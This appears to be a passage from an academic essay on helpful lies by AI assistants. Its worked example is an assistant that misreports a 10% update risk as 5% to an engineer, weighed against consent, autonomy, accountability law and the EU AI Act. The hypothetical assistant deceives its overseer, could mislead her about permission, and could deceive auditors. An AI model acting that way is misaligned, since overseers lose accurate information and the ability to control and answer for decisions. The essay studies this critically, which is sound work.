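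One reply is that a person can be worse off without noticing. On a *preference-based* view of welfare, her life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. Someone who wants her friends to be loyal is worse off if they secretly betray her. If the engineer wants to decide using true figures, the lie frustrates that preference even as it satisfies others.

Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is the usual test of this idea. A person floats in a tank while a machine gives her all kinds of wonderful experiences. If experience were all that mattered, everyone would have good reason to get in. People who would refuse, even assuming the machine never fails, seem to care about something beyond how their lives feel.

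The test counts against hedonism, but it is weaker evidence about helpful lies. The machine replaces a whole life with an illusion, whereas the engineer has a working system and expects to save real hours. Some people might also refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have. The preference-based reply protects only those who have the relevant preference. If the engineer doesn't care whether the figure is true, the lie frustrates none of her preferences, though on Korsgaard's view it would still wrong her.

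### A model with more than one scale

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a formal alternative to a single reward. It draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A *functioning vector* $b$ describes one way a person might live. It depends on her resources $x$, which include information, on her own characteristics $c$, on her society $s$, and on how she uses her resources, $f$:

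$$b = f(x; s, c)$$

$Q$ is the set of lives she could attain in this way. Another function, $r(b)$, measures how far each life gives her access to basic capabilities such as bodily health and practical reason. A vector of thresholds, written here as $\tau$, sets the minimum for each capability. The lives in $Q$ that meet every minimum make up $Q^*$, her *real freedom*.

How well a life serves her own goals is a separate matter. The valuation $v(b)$ gives one score for each goal, such as career and family, and London and Heidari do not combine the scores. A single utility scale, they argue, assumes that every part of a life can be traded against every other, which Kantians reject. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Her *maximal lives* are those that no attainable life beats in this sense:

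$$M(Q,v) = \{\, b \in Q : \text{no } b' \in Q \text{ has } v(b') \succ v(b) \,\}$$

An interaction that changes her options from $Q$ to $Q'$ is permissible only if it leaves $Q^*$ nonempty, so that she can still live above every threshold. For every life in $M(Q,v)$, $Q'$ must also contain one that is at least as good on every goal.

London and Heidari define deception as shaping the information available to someone so that she chooses the option the deceiver prefers instead of the one she prefers. The deceiver might hide an option, misrepresent whether it is feasible, or make it look worse than it is. This definition is hard to apply to a common-payoff game. The engineer, like the assistant, prefers to run the update if we go by her considered values, but she prefers to stop it if we go by the rule she actually follows. The lie counts as deception only if the option she prefers is the one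 she would have chosen without the lie, which seems to be what London and Heidari mean.

Even then, the lie probably breaks neither condition. It doesn't push her below any basic threshold, and it doesn't take away any life she values unless one of her goals is to make such decisions on true information. Ruling out the lie requires their account of paternalism.

They illustrate justified paternalism with two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto a downtown train. The other drags him off and then explains. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

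- the friend who intervenes knows what the other would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly
- the other is ignorant of a fact that would lead him to choose it
- there is no way to tell him in time
- the intervention costs him no more than the mistake would risk

Applied to the engineer, these conditions give the following results:

| The assistant's report | Does the model allow it? | Why |
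|---|---|---|
| "5%" for a 10% risk, with time to explain | No | The assistant could tell her what she needs to know |
| "5%" for a 10% risk, with no time to explain | Yes, if it knows her values | She would run the update if she were informed, and the lie costs her little |
| "5%" for a 10% risk, after she has done the sum and still prefers caution | No | She is acting on her considered values |
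| "1%" for a 4% risk, to spare her worry | It doesn't clearly forbid it | The lie changes no choice and removes no option |

In the previous section, a shared reward favoured the lie because an explanation would take fifteen minutes. London and Heidari's conditions forbid the lie because the explanation, though slow, is still possible. Their exception for emergencies is also narrower than it looks, because someone can read "10%, but anything below 20% is worth running" in seconds, though checking it takes longer.

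London and Heidari warn that their account of justified paternalism doesn't support designing AI systems to act paternalistically, because such cases are rare and a system is likely to misjudge what someone values. But their conditions don't require anyone to reveal the intervention afterwards. The friend on the platform explains himself at once, while the engineer never learns what happened.

### Autonomy as a good and autonomy as a right

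The engineer's autonomy might matter in either of two ways. It may be one of the things that make her life go well, or it may be a right, which limits what others may do to her even for her own good.

If autonomy is part of her good, it can be weighed against other things. Suppose deciding from a true figure is worth $w$ hours to her. The lie yields 5 hours, and the truth with an explanation yields $4.75 + w$, so the explanation is better if $w$ is more than 0.25. If the assistant can report only the bare figure, she will stop the update, and honesty is better only if $w$ is more than 5. Whatever $w$ is, a large enough benefit from the lie will outweigh it.

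Some philosophers treat rights as absolute, so that no benefit can justify violating one. On this view, paternalistic lies are always wrong if they always violate a right to autonomy. As Stokke points out, this could still allow lying to the murderer at the door, because the right may cover only decisions about one's own life. Others, including Augustine and Aquinas, hold that lying itself is always wrong.

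Most people think that lying is sometimes permissible, and a right to autonomy can allow for this. Stokke discusses Thomas Hill's version, a right to make one's own decisions about matters that deeply affect one's life, without manipulation or similar interference. This right can be overridden only to prevent a major disaster or to protect a more stringent right. In Hill's example, a woman hides information from her roommate to stop the roommate from calling a former boyfriend. This would be justified only if the couple's getting back together would be a disaster. Saving five hours of work doesn't justify overriding the right, though a routine software update may not affect the engineer's life deeply enough for the right to apply.

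On another view, everyone has a duty not to lie, but weightier considerations can override it. Stokke uses this view to compare the lie to the murderer with a husband's lie to his suicidal wife that there are no sleeping pills in the house. Both lies may save a life, so anyone who thinks the husband's is harder to justify must believe that paternalism adds to the wrong. Treating lost autonomy as one harm among others does not easily explain this, since the loss would have to rival the harm of a suicide. A separate duty not to interfere with people's decisions about their own lives explains it better.

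Such a right or duty is hard to define, because few decisions concern only the person who makes them, as Sheintul notes in discussing Mill. A failed update would take up 40 hours of the engineer's time, but it might also inconvenience her colleagues and customers. Lying to her to protect them would not be paternalistic.

In his older article *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds both kinds of argument in Mill. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it can establish only a presumption against interfering. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice. The two can conflict even when only autonomy is at stake. Suppose the assistant could get the engineer to drop her 5% rule by falsely telling her that all her colleagues use 20%. She would then make hundreds of decisions using true figures and a rule that serves her goals. This lie may well be worth telling if autonomy is a good to be promoted,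 but if she has a right not to be deceived about such things, the autonomy she would gain later does not make the lie permissible.

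## Consent: what the human agreed to be told

Suppose a surgeon performs the same operation on two patients, and both recover equally well. The first patient agreed to it. The second agreed only to a different operation, and the surgeon added this one while the patient was under anaesthetic. The surgeon has seriously wronged the second patient, despite the equally good outcome. Philosophers sometimes speak of the moral "magic" of consent, because it can make a wrongful act permissible without changing the act's results. A reward that depends only on results gives both operations the same score.

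In medicine, valid consent has four main elements. The doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, choose voluntarily, and actually authorise the treatment. The engineer authorises the update, and she does so voluntarily, since nobody threatens her. But the false "5%" undermines both the disclosure and her understanding.

The philosopher O'Neill points out in *Some limits of informed consent* that consent is a propositional attitude. Like a belief, it concerns something under a description, and it need not carry over to other true descriptions of the same thing. The engineer ran an update with a 10% risk, but she had only agreed to run one with a 5% risk.

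O'Neill thinks autonomy is a poor basis for requiring consent, because people mean too many things by it. She thinks a better reason is that consent assures patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* objects that this can't be the whole reason. If a patient misunderstands a serious risk after an excellent explanation, the doctor should try again, even though nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. The assistant fails even O'Neill's narrower test, so the objection doesn't help it.

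Consent also protects refusals that rest on a mistake. The encyclopedia describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. Medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. The engineer's refusal of a 10% risk is also a mistake by her own standards, and the lie bypasses that refusal.

A software update requires less strict consent than surgery. According to the encyclopedia, the need for strict consent grows with the risk, the importance of the choice, and how private a part of the body is involved. A busy nurse needn't explain the remote risks of a blood test to a patient who knows nothing about them, but the nurse would usually be wrong to exploit that ignorance. Similarly, the assistant can leave a lot out of a routine report, but a false figure is harder to excuse.

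### From concealment to disclosure

Doctors' old ideal, set out in a Hippocratic text, was to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, because many patients had got worse after hearing about it. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) quotes this advice and explains its logic: if the patient's health is the overriding objective, deciding what to tell her is part of treating her, and doctors should decide it. A common-payoff model likewise treats the assistant's reports as actions to choose for their effects.

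An American court rejected this view in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon had not told a young man that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant, even if their profession does not customarily do so. It accepted a *therapeutic privilege* to withhold information that would itself harm the patient, but not to withhold information merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks necessary.

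The British case concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. She had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she thought the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small, and that women who heard about the problem would ask for caesareans, which she believed were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he lost oxygen and developed cerebral palsy.

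The obstetrician reasoned much as the assistant does. Each knew of a risk of about 10%, expected the other person to react too cautiously, and controlled what that person heard. The court ruled for Montgomery. A doctor may argue for the option she prefers, but must take care that the patient knows the considerations on both sides.

The court said that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part is a problem for the assistant, which lies because it knows this engineer won't accept a 10% risk, even though a reasonable engineer might accept it without much thought.

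Under a narrow therapeutic privilege, doctors may still withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. They also needn't discuss risks with someone who has made it clear that she would rather not hear about them. But the court warned that doctors must not use the privilege to prevent a choice they consider bad for the patient. Hearing "10%" could harm the engineer only by leading her to stop the update. The privilege also covers only silence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't permit outright lies.

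Montgomery's case differs from the engineer's in two important ways. The judges clearly doubted that the obstetrician was right about her patient's interests, whereas the assistant is right about the engineer's. Montgomery's son also suffered a terrible injury, without which she would have had no claim for damages, and the court had to ask whether she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the risk.

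But the duty to inform her didn't depend on how the birth went. In an earlier case, *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a patient won damages over an undisclosed risk of 1–2% without having to prove that she would never have had the operation. The judges were protecting her right to choose as well as her health.

### Agreeing in advance to a lie

Perhaps consent can make a lie permissible, as it can surgery. Researchers who study placebos have tried to obtain consent to being lied to. They use the *balanced placebo design* to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of expecting it. Some participants receive the drug and others a placebo, and the researchers tell half of each group the truth about what they are getting and lie to the other half.

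Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose that participants authorise the deception before they enrol. Participants would read in the consent form that the researchers have misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that someone will explain the deception at the end. Miller and colleagues argue that the explanation alone would not be enough, because it can't cancel the wrong of deceiving someone without permission, just as compensation doesn't cancel the violation of a right.

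Warning participants that they might be deceived apparently didn't make them suspicious or spoil the results in two experiments that Miller and colleagues describe. In one, Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive painful electric shocks. Students who had read that a few experiments involve deception were as anxious as those who had not, and their pulse and breathing were no different. In the other, Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Half the students had read beforehand that the researchers might deliberately misinform them, but this didn't affect how they assigned responsibility. Both studies were small, and Miller and colleagues point out that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning.

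A warning might also discourage people from enrolling. Miller and colleagues reply that this would show that those people don't want researchers to deceive them, and so wouldn't justify leaving out the warning.

The warning participants receive can be much milder than the deception that follows. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (2018), an experiment on how expectations affect mental performance, warned participants that they might be "incompletely informed". The researchers then told some participants who were receiving the real training that they were in the control group. Miller and colleagues had criticised similar wording in an earlier drug study as an understatement.

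The engineer could sign a consent form like theirs, but it wouldn't cover the false "5%", because the form guarantees that participants know the major risks and the assistant lies about the risk. She would also have to learn the truth afterwards, which we have assumed she never does.

### Placebos that patients know about

Some benefits that seem to require deception may be possible without it. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic disorder that causes abdominal pain. The researchers randomly assigned 37 patients to take placebo pills for three weeks and 43 to receive no treatment, and staff gave both groups similar attention. The bottles were labelled "placebo pills". Staff explained that the pills contained no medicine, but also that placebo effects are powerful and that the body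 can respond automatically, as Pavlov's dogs did to a bell.

At the end of the trial, 59% of the placebo group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the untreated group. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the untreated group 3.9.

Unlike this trial, a larger one compared open placebos with concealed ones. *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo Treatment in a Randomized Trial* reports that the researchers randomised 340 patients with the same disorder to six weeks of open-label placebo, double-blind placebo or no pill, with a small fourth group taking peppermint oil. According to ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021), a news report from an association of clinical researchers, the open placebo did better than no pill and about as well as the double-blind one. However, patients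 in a double-blind trial know they may be taking a placebo, so the trial did not compare honesty with an outright lie.

*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants. Open-label placebos improved outcomes by an average of 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups. The effect was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for objective measures, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Since participants knew which group they were in, some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

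So honesty can preserve at least some of the benefit when the aim is for someone to feel better. The false "5%" is instead meant to get the engineer to approve the update, and it may lose more of its effect if the engineer is told it is false.

### Announcing the policy

Suppose the assistant tells the engineer, "I may report risks up to 20% as 5%", and she agrees. Half of the updates have a true risk of 5% and the other half 10%. As before, an update with risk $p$ is worth $10 - 50p$ hours, and she stops any update she believes is riskier than 5%.

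If the assistant reports honestly, she runs only the updates with a 5% risk. Each is worth 7.5 hours, so the team averages 3.75 hours over all updates. If the assistant secretly reports every 10% risk as 5%, she runs every update and the average rises to 6.25 hours.

Now suppose she knows the policy and expects the assistant to disguise a fraction $q$ of the 10% updates. When she reads "5%", she should put the average risk at

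$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 5\% + 0.5q \cdot 10\%}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{5 + 10q}{1 + q}\,\%.$$

This estimate is 7.5% if $q$ is 1 and above 5% whenever $q$ is above 0. If she applies her rule to it, she stops every update, including those whose risk really is 5%. The announcement removes both the gain from lying and the gain from honest reports.

In an earlier example, the vague label "routine" survived disclosure because it grouped the riskier updates with much safer ones. Here, even the safer updates are at her limit for risk.

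She could instead decide to run whatever the assistant marks "5%", whether or not she believes the figure:

| Arrangement | Average risk she believes when she reads "5%" | Updates she runs | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 5% | the 5% updates | 3.75 |
| Secret lie about every 10% update | 5% | all | 6.25 |
| Announced policy ($q=1$), she keeps her rule | 7.5% | none | 0 |
| Announced policy ($q=1$), she follows the assistant's advice | 7.5% | all | 6.25 |

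The last arrangement gives the team everything the lie would have gained, without deceiving anyone. But she has now delegated the decision, so the assistant doesn't need the false figure and could just write "run it".

She might also agree to the policy, forget about it, and go back to taking "5%" literally. The lie would then work, and she would in some sense have consented to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a patient asks her doctor to lie to her if her prognosis is hopeless. It reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket permission for a doctor to do whatever seems best, but says a waiver is easier to accept if the patient can take it back.

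Permission for a lie has to be fairly general. If the assistant asks the engineer, "May I tell you that this update's 10% risk is 5%?", she learns the true figure from the question. O'Neill argues that completely specific consent is an illusion, so generality alone doesn't make consent invalid. A patient agrees to an operation without agreeing to each stitch. O'Neill would let people control how much information they receive and withdraw their consent. For example, the engineer could have a button that shows the true figure, though the team would lose the gain whenever she pressed it and stopped an update.

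But to give informed general permission, the engineer needs to know why the assistant would ever want to understate a risk. It would do so because her 5% rule is too strict for her own goals. Once she understands this, she can change the rule and no longer needs the lie.

Informed permission makes more sense for someone who knows that her rule is bad but can't stop following it. Perhaps she panics whenever she sees a two-digit risk. If the number on the screen causes the panic, an announced "5%" might keep her calm even though she knows it could mean 10%, much as a placebo may help a patient who knows what it is. That would help her without deceiving her. If only a false belief can calm her, she has to forget what she agreed to, and then she can't withdraw her permission. Regular reminders would let her withdraw it, but they would also bring back her doubts.

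Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, ask but don't answer whether a user agreement might one day include consent to deception for the greater good. A clause that nobody reads would surely not be enough. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

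### What she would have agreed to

When a patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, doctors often justify emergency treatment by saying that she would have consented. This *hypothetical consent* is a prediction about her, not actual permission, but it is a reasonable substitute when she can't answer. The engineer can answer, but asking whether she consents to the lie would reveal it to her.

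Swaminathan and Danks argue in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) that hypothetical consent can help justify hidden adjustments by an AI system. Their main example is a doctor who enjoys interesting surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. A diagnostic system rewarded for the accuracy of the team's diagnoses will learn to report these patients as less sick than they are, to offset the doctor's upward adjustment.

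As in a common-payoff game, the system's best policy depends on how its partner actually behaves. Swaminathan and Danks say that adaptive systems will inevitably compensate for users whose goals differ from the team's. However, they assume in their proof that some other report earns more with the real doctor than the report that would be best with an ideal doctor.

They also suggest that the system would not need to compensate if it fully adopted the user's goals. But the engineer's assistant has exactly her goals and still compensates, because her rule serves them badly.

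Swaminathan and Danks list five conditions that are together sufficient to make hidden compensation permissible. The engineer's case does not clearly meet all of them:

1. *There is good evidence that the user's values harm someone.* The person harmed may be the user. The engineer's rule does cost her time, though it is a habit and not really one of her values.
2. *There is good reason to believe that a reasonable person in the affected group would consent if told in advance.* A reasonable engineer would agree to run the update. It doesn't follow that she would agree to the lie, since she could ask to see the calculation instead.
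3. *The team's goal has significantly more moral weight than the user's, and is achievable.* The goal is achievable, but five hours of work is a modest benefit. The condition fits the surgery example better, because a patient's health matters much more than a doctor's enjoyment.
4. *The system compensates no more than it needs to.* The assistant meets this condition, because "5%" is the highest figure she will accept.
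5. *The system actively reduces any harm from the compensation.* Someone who believes the risk is 5% may not prepare for a failure. The assistant could partly make up for this by arranging a quick way to reverse the update.

They add that one shouldn't deceive someone if there is another way to reach the goal. A fifteen-minute explanation is another way, so the lie fails this condition even if it meets the others. That doesn't prove the lie wrong, because the conditions are sufficient for deception to be permissible but not necessary.

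A more general problem with the second condition is that it concerns the people the compensation benefits, who may not be the people it deceives. In the surgery example, the system needs to predict the patients' consent but not the doctor's. Swaminathan and Danks's earlier paper, *When Can My AI Lie?* (2023), likewise defends adjustments unknown to a biased user whose decisions affect other people. Protecting patients may well justify deceiving the doctor, but it doesn't mean the doctor has consented, even hypothetically. Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that consent is a very difficult issue here, partly because asking for it could undo the benefit.

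### Consent as part of the state

A modeller can represent actual consent without changing the reward. Add a variable $c$ to the state, equal to 1 if the engineer has given the assistant permission to understate risks and 0 if she hasn't. If the tests show a risk of $x$, the assistant may choose its report from

$$A^A(c, x) = \begin{cases} \{x,\ 5\%\} & \text{if } c = 1 \text{ and } 5\% < x \le 20\% \\ \{x\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

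Only the engineer's actions can change $c$, and she can set it back to 0 at any time. Two histories can now contain the same update, false report and reward, but the report may be allowed in only one of them. This needs little new mathematics, since modellers often let the available actions depend on the state.

Obtaining the permission is harder to model. If the engineer keeps taking "5%" literally, $c = 1$ is worth an extra 2.5 hours per update in the example above. The assistant therefore has a reason to seek her permission, and perhaps to mislead her about what it involves. The modeller could prevent such deception by allowing $c$ to change to 1 only after an accurate explanation. Even then, $c$ would record that she agreed but not whether she understood.

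The engineer also knows the value of $c$, so it can affect how she reads the reports. If she suspects that the assistant is using its permission, she will stop every update marked "5%", and the average will fall from 3.75 hours to 0 even if every report is true. The assistant would then do better to decline the permission.

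## Accountability: who answers for a decision made on false information

An engineer who lets her assistant understate risks gives up her own claim to the truth, but she can't give up anyone else's. Suppose she has promised her customers that she will stop any update with a risk above 5%. Her limit is now a commitment, and other people may ask whether she has kept to it.

Being *accountable* means owing somebody an explanation of what one has done and being open to their praise or blame for it. The common-payoff game has two players, the engineer and the assistant, but the engineer answers to her customers, her manager and perhaps an auditor, not to the assistant. If these people appear in the game at all, they are part of the state of the world, so they take no actions and can't ask her for an explanation.

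Adding the customers as a third player would not solve this. People want accountability largely because decision-makers may have different interests from theirs, and in a common-payoff game all players have the same interests.

### A broken promise and a false record

As before, the assistant reports a 10% risk as 5%. The engineer runs the update and signs a record stating that the risk was 5%, within the agreed limit. The expected payoff, which counts only working hours, rises by 5 hours, but she has unknowingly broken her promise and signed a false record.

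The customers presumably wanted protection from failures, even if she promised only to act on the risk that the assistant reports. Her promise led them to believe that a hundred updates like this one would cause no more than five failures on average, but the actual average was ten.

Nine times out of ten, the update works, the team gains 10 hours and nobody looks at the record. Otherwise it fails, the team loses 40 hours, and the customers ask why she approved it. She sincerely replies that the risk was 5%, and they may blame bad luck, since updates with a 5% risk do sometimes fail. The payoffs differ by 50 hours, but in both cases she has broken her promise and can't give a true account of her decision, though only the failure gives anyone a reason to ask for one.

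If the person who made the promise cares about keeping it, a modeller could add a penalty for breaking it. But a large enough gain would outweigh that penalty, just as it could outweigh the value of her autonomy, even though only the customers can release her from the promise.

### What ignorance excuses

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), states the common view that we can hold someone responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and is free to choose among suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts. The first requirement is the *knowledge condition*. The engineer was free to stop the update, but she didn't know that the real risk was 10%, so she isn't to blame for running an update with that risk.

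This excuse is only partial, because the engineer knowingly accepted a 5% risk and still has to answer for that. Nor does ignorance excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. The engineer would be similarly at fault if she had ignored signs that the assistant's figures were unreliable. But nobody can check everything. Pilots rely on mechanics and inspectors, and she had no time to read the code.

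The engineer also can't give her customers the excuse that the assistant deceived her, because she doesn't know it did. If they blame her for the failure, she may well agree with them.

### Where the responsibility goes

Matthias explains that we usually hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible for one that doesn't. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Responsibility depends on control, and the manufacturer's instructions give the operator control by telling him what the machine will do.

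Machines that learn complicate accountability. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can reply that it could not have predicted what the elevator would learn. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap* because nobody had enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

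The assistant's lie seems to fall into the same gap. The engineer didn't know about it, and no programmer wrote it. But the developer has a weaker excuse than the elevator's manufacturer. Although nobody could have predicted this particular "5%", a developer can predict that an assistant built to maximise a shared reward will sometimes lie. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. So if anyone discovers the lie, there is probably someone to hold responsible for it.

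If nobody else answers for a decision made on false information, the engineer who made it may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects a complex system's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it.

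One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish argues that the operators made the wrong decisions because they had the wrong information.

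Nobody intended the tank to mislead the operators, and investigators later identified the problems with the control room. The engineer's assistant misleads her deliberately, and nobody will correct the record unless someone discovers the lie.

### Whom people blame

People who know the whole story may judge the engineer more kindly. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts, then rated how far each party caused the losses and deserved blame, from 0 to 100. One experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

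| What happened in the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The second story is closest to the engineer's, because the user has a harmless goal and the AI chooses a wrongful way to pursue it. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but not simply because it was a machine. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, participants' average blame was about 94 for the human and about 25 for the AI.

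Another experiment added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses and rated the user lower than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This counts against the idea that people stop looking for a responsible human once an AI has acted on its own.

These results suggest that people would mostly excuse the engineer if they knew about the lie. However, no AI in these stories deceives an overseer, and the participants knew who had done what. Customers who saw only the signed record would instead think the engineer had accepted a small risk on her assistant's advice. Even if they did blame the assistant, it couldn't compensate them.

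### Control that someone can answer for

The engineer's approval may not settle who answers for the decision, even though a human made the final choice. In the debate over autonomous weapons, critics object that a person can be "in the loop" and do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They call for *meaningful human control*, which philosophers have analysed into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

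*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It also requires that the people using the system would believe something different if the facts were different. The assistant responds to the engineer's wish to save time but not to her promise. It also fails the second requirement, because she will believe the risk is 5% whether the tests show 5%, 10% or 20%.

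*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The engineer knows that her customers will hold her responsible, but not that the assistant lies. The developer may know that it lies, but assume that the engineer answers for whatever she approves. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though a human approved every update.

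Tracking is a limited test for helpful lies. If the engineer had made no promise, the assistant would serve her reasons very well, and only the requirement about her beliefs would count against it.

### What the law requires

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know the principal would want, or that are material to their duties. Agents may withhold such facts if sharing them would violate a superior duty to someone else, but the section makes no exception for facts that would lead the principal to decide badly. A human assistant who hid the 10% figure would therefore seem to breach the duty, even if the update went well. But software isn't a legal person, so the duty doesn't bind the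 engineer's assistant.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the companies that supply and use AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that meet three conditions (quoted from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the amended Act). The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm* to her or someone else.

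The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that all of these conditions must be met at once. The developer need not have intended the deception. The Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance, which is how the engineer's assistant came to lie. The false "5%" also leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

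But the lie is unlikely to cause significant harm, which the European Commission takes to mean a significant adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or their financial or economic interests. At worst, the engineer loses a week's work. The Commission says the ban is partly meant to protect individual autonomy, but losing the chance to make an informed decision isn't enough to trigger it. The ban therefore doesn't cover deception that helps the person deceived and is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

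A lie that helps on average could still fall under Article 5's ban. If a failed update could shut down a hospital's systems, a 10% chance of failure might make significant harm reasonably likely, whatever the expected payoff. Other EU laws, such as consumer protection law, may prohibit deception that Article 5 allows.

Article 14 concerns human oversight and applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the engineer's assistant were a high-risk system, it would meet only some of these requirements:

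| What the overseer must be able to do | Can the deceived engineer do it? |
|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | No, because she doesn't know that it changes the figures |
| remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Yes, but this won't tell her which figure is false |
| interpret the output correctly | No, because she takes "5%" literally |
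| disregard, override or reverse the output | Yes |
| intervene or stop the system | Yes |

She has all the controls she needs but not the information to use them well. Article 14 doesn't mention deception, and its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Still, a provider would find it hard to argue that an overseer can correctly interpret figures that the system secretly falsifies. Unlike Article 5, Article 14 doesn't depend on showing that a particular lie causes significant harm.

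Article 14 does not yet apply. In the amending regulation, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The ban on harmful deception in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. An assistant that reports on routine software updates would probably not count as high-risk.

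### A true log for auditors

Perhaps accountability requires only that someone can find out the truth. The assistant could show the engineer "5%" and record the true figure, "10%", and its reason for misleading her in a log that only auditors can read.

This would solve much of the problem. If the update failed, the auditors could work out why she had approved it and see that she was not at fault. They could then ask the developer to explain the assistant's behaviour, or ask her employer why it chose such an assistant. If someone at either company had understood that the assistant would lie and accepted responsibility for it, the system might even meet the tracing condition.

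But the engineer would still have broken her promise before anybody read the log. Her signed record would still be false, and would now contradict the assistant's. She still couldn't explain her own decision, and the auditors would know more about it than she did. They couldn't easily clear her name without revealing the lie to her. If they kept it secret so that the assistant could keep helping her, they would be taking part in the deception.

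Auditors who read the log before the update ran could protect the customers by enforcing the 5% limit. But the team would then lose its expected gain of 5 hours, so the shared reward would give the assistant the same reason to deceive the auditors as it had to deceive the engineer. If the auditors read the log only afterwards, the reward for this update would be the same whether the log was true or false. In either case, the shared reward would give the assistant no reason to write a true log, so the developer would have to require one separately.

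## Whether the human is still in control

The engineer can always stop the update, but a working stop button isn't enough to put her in control. She also has to press it when she would want to, and the decision has to be hers. *Legitimacy of control* means a person's standing to decide and her real ability to do so based on true information.

With the false "5%", the button still works and she is still officially in charge, but she can't accept or refuse the risk she is actually running. Whether she still presses the button when she would want to depends on whether we judge what she would want by her rule or by her considered values. A formal definition of control has to use one or the other, and only a definition based on her rule lets us detect a helpful lie.

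### When the best team doesn't ask her

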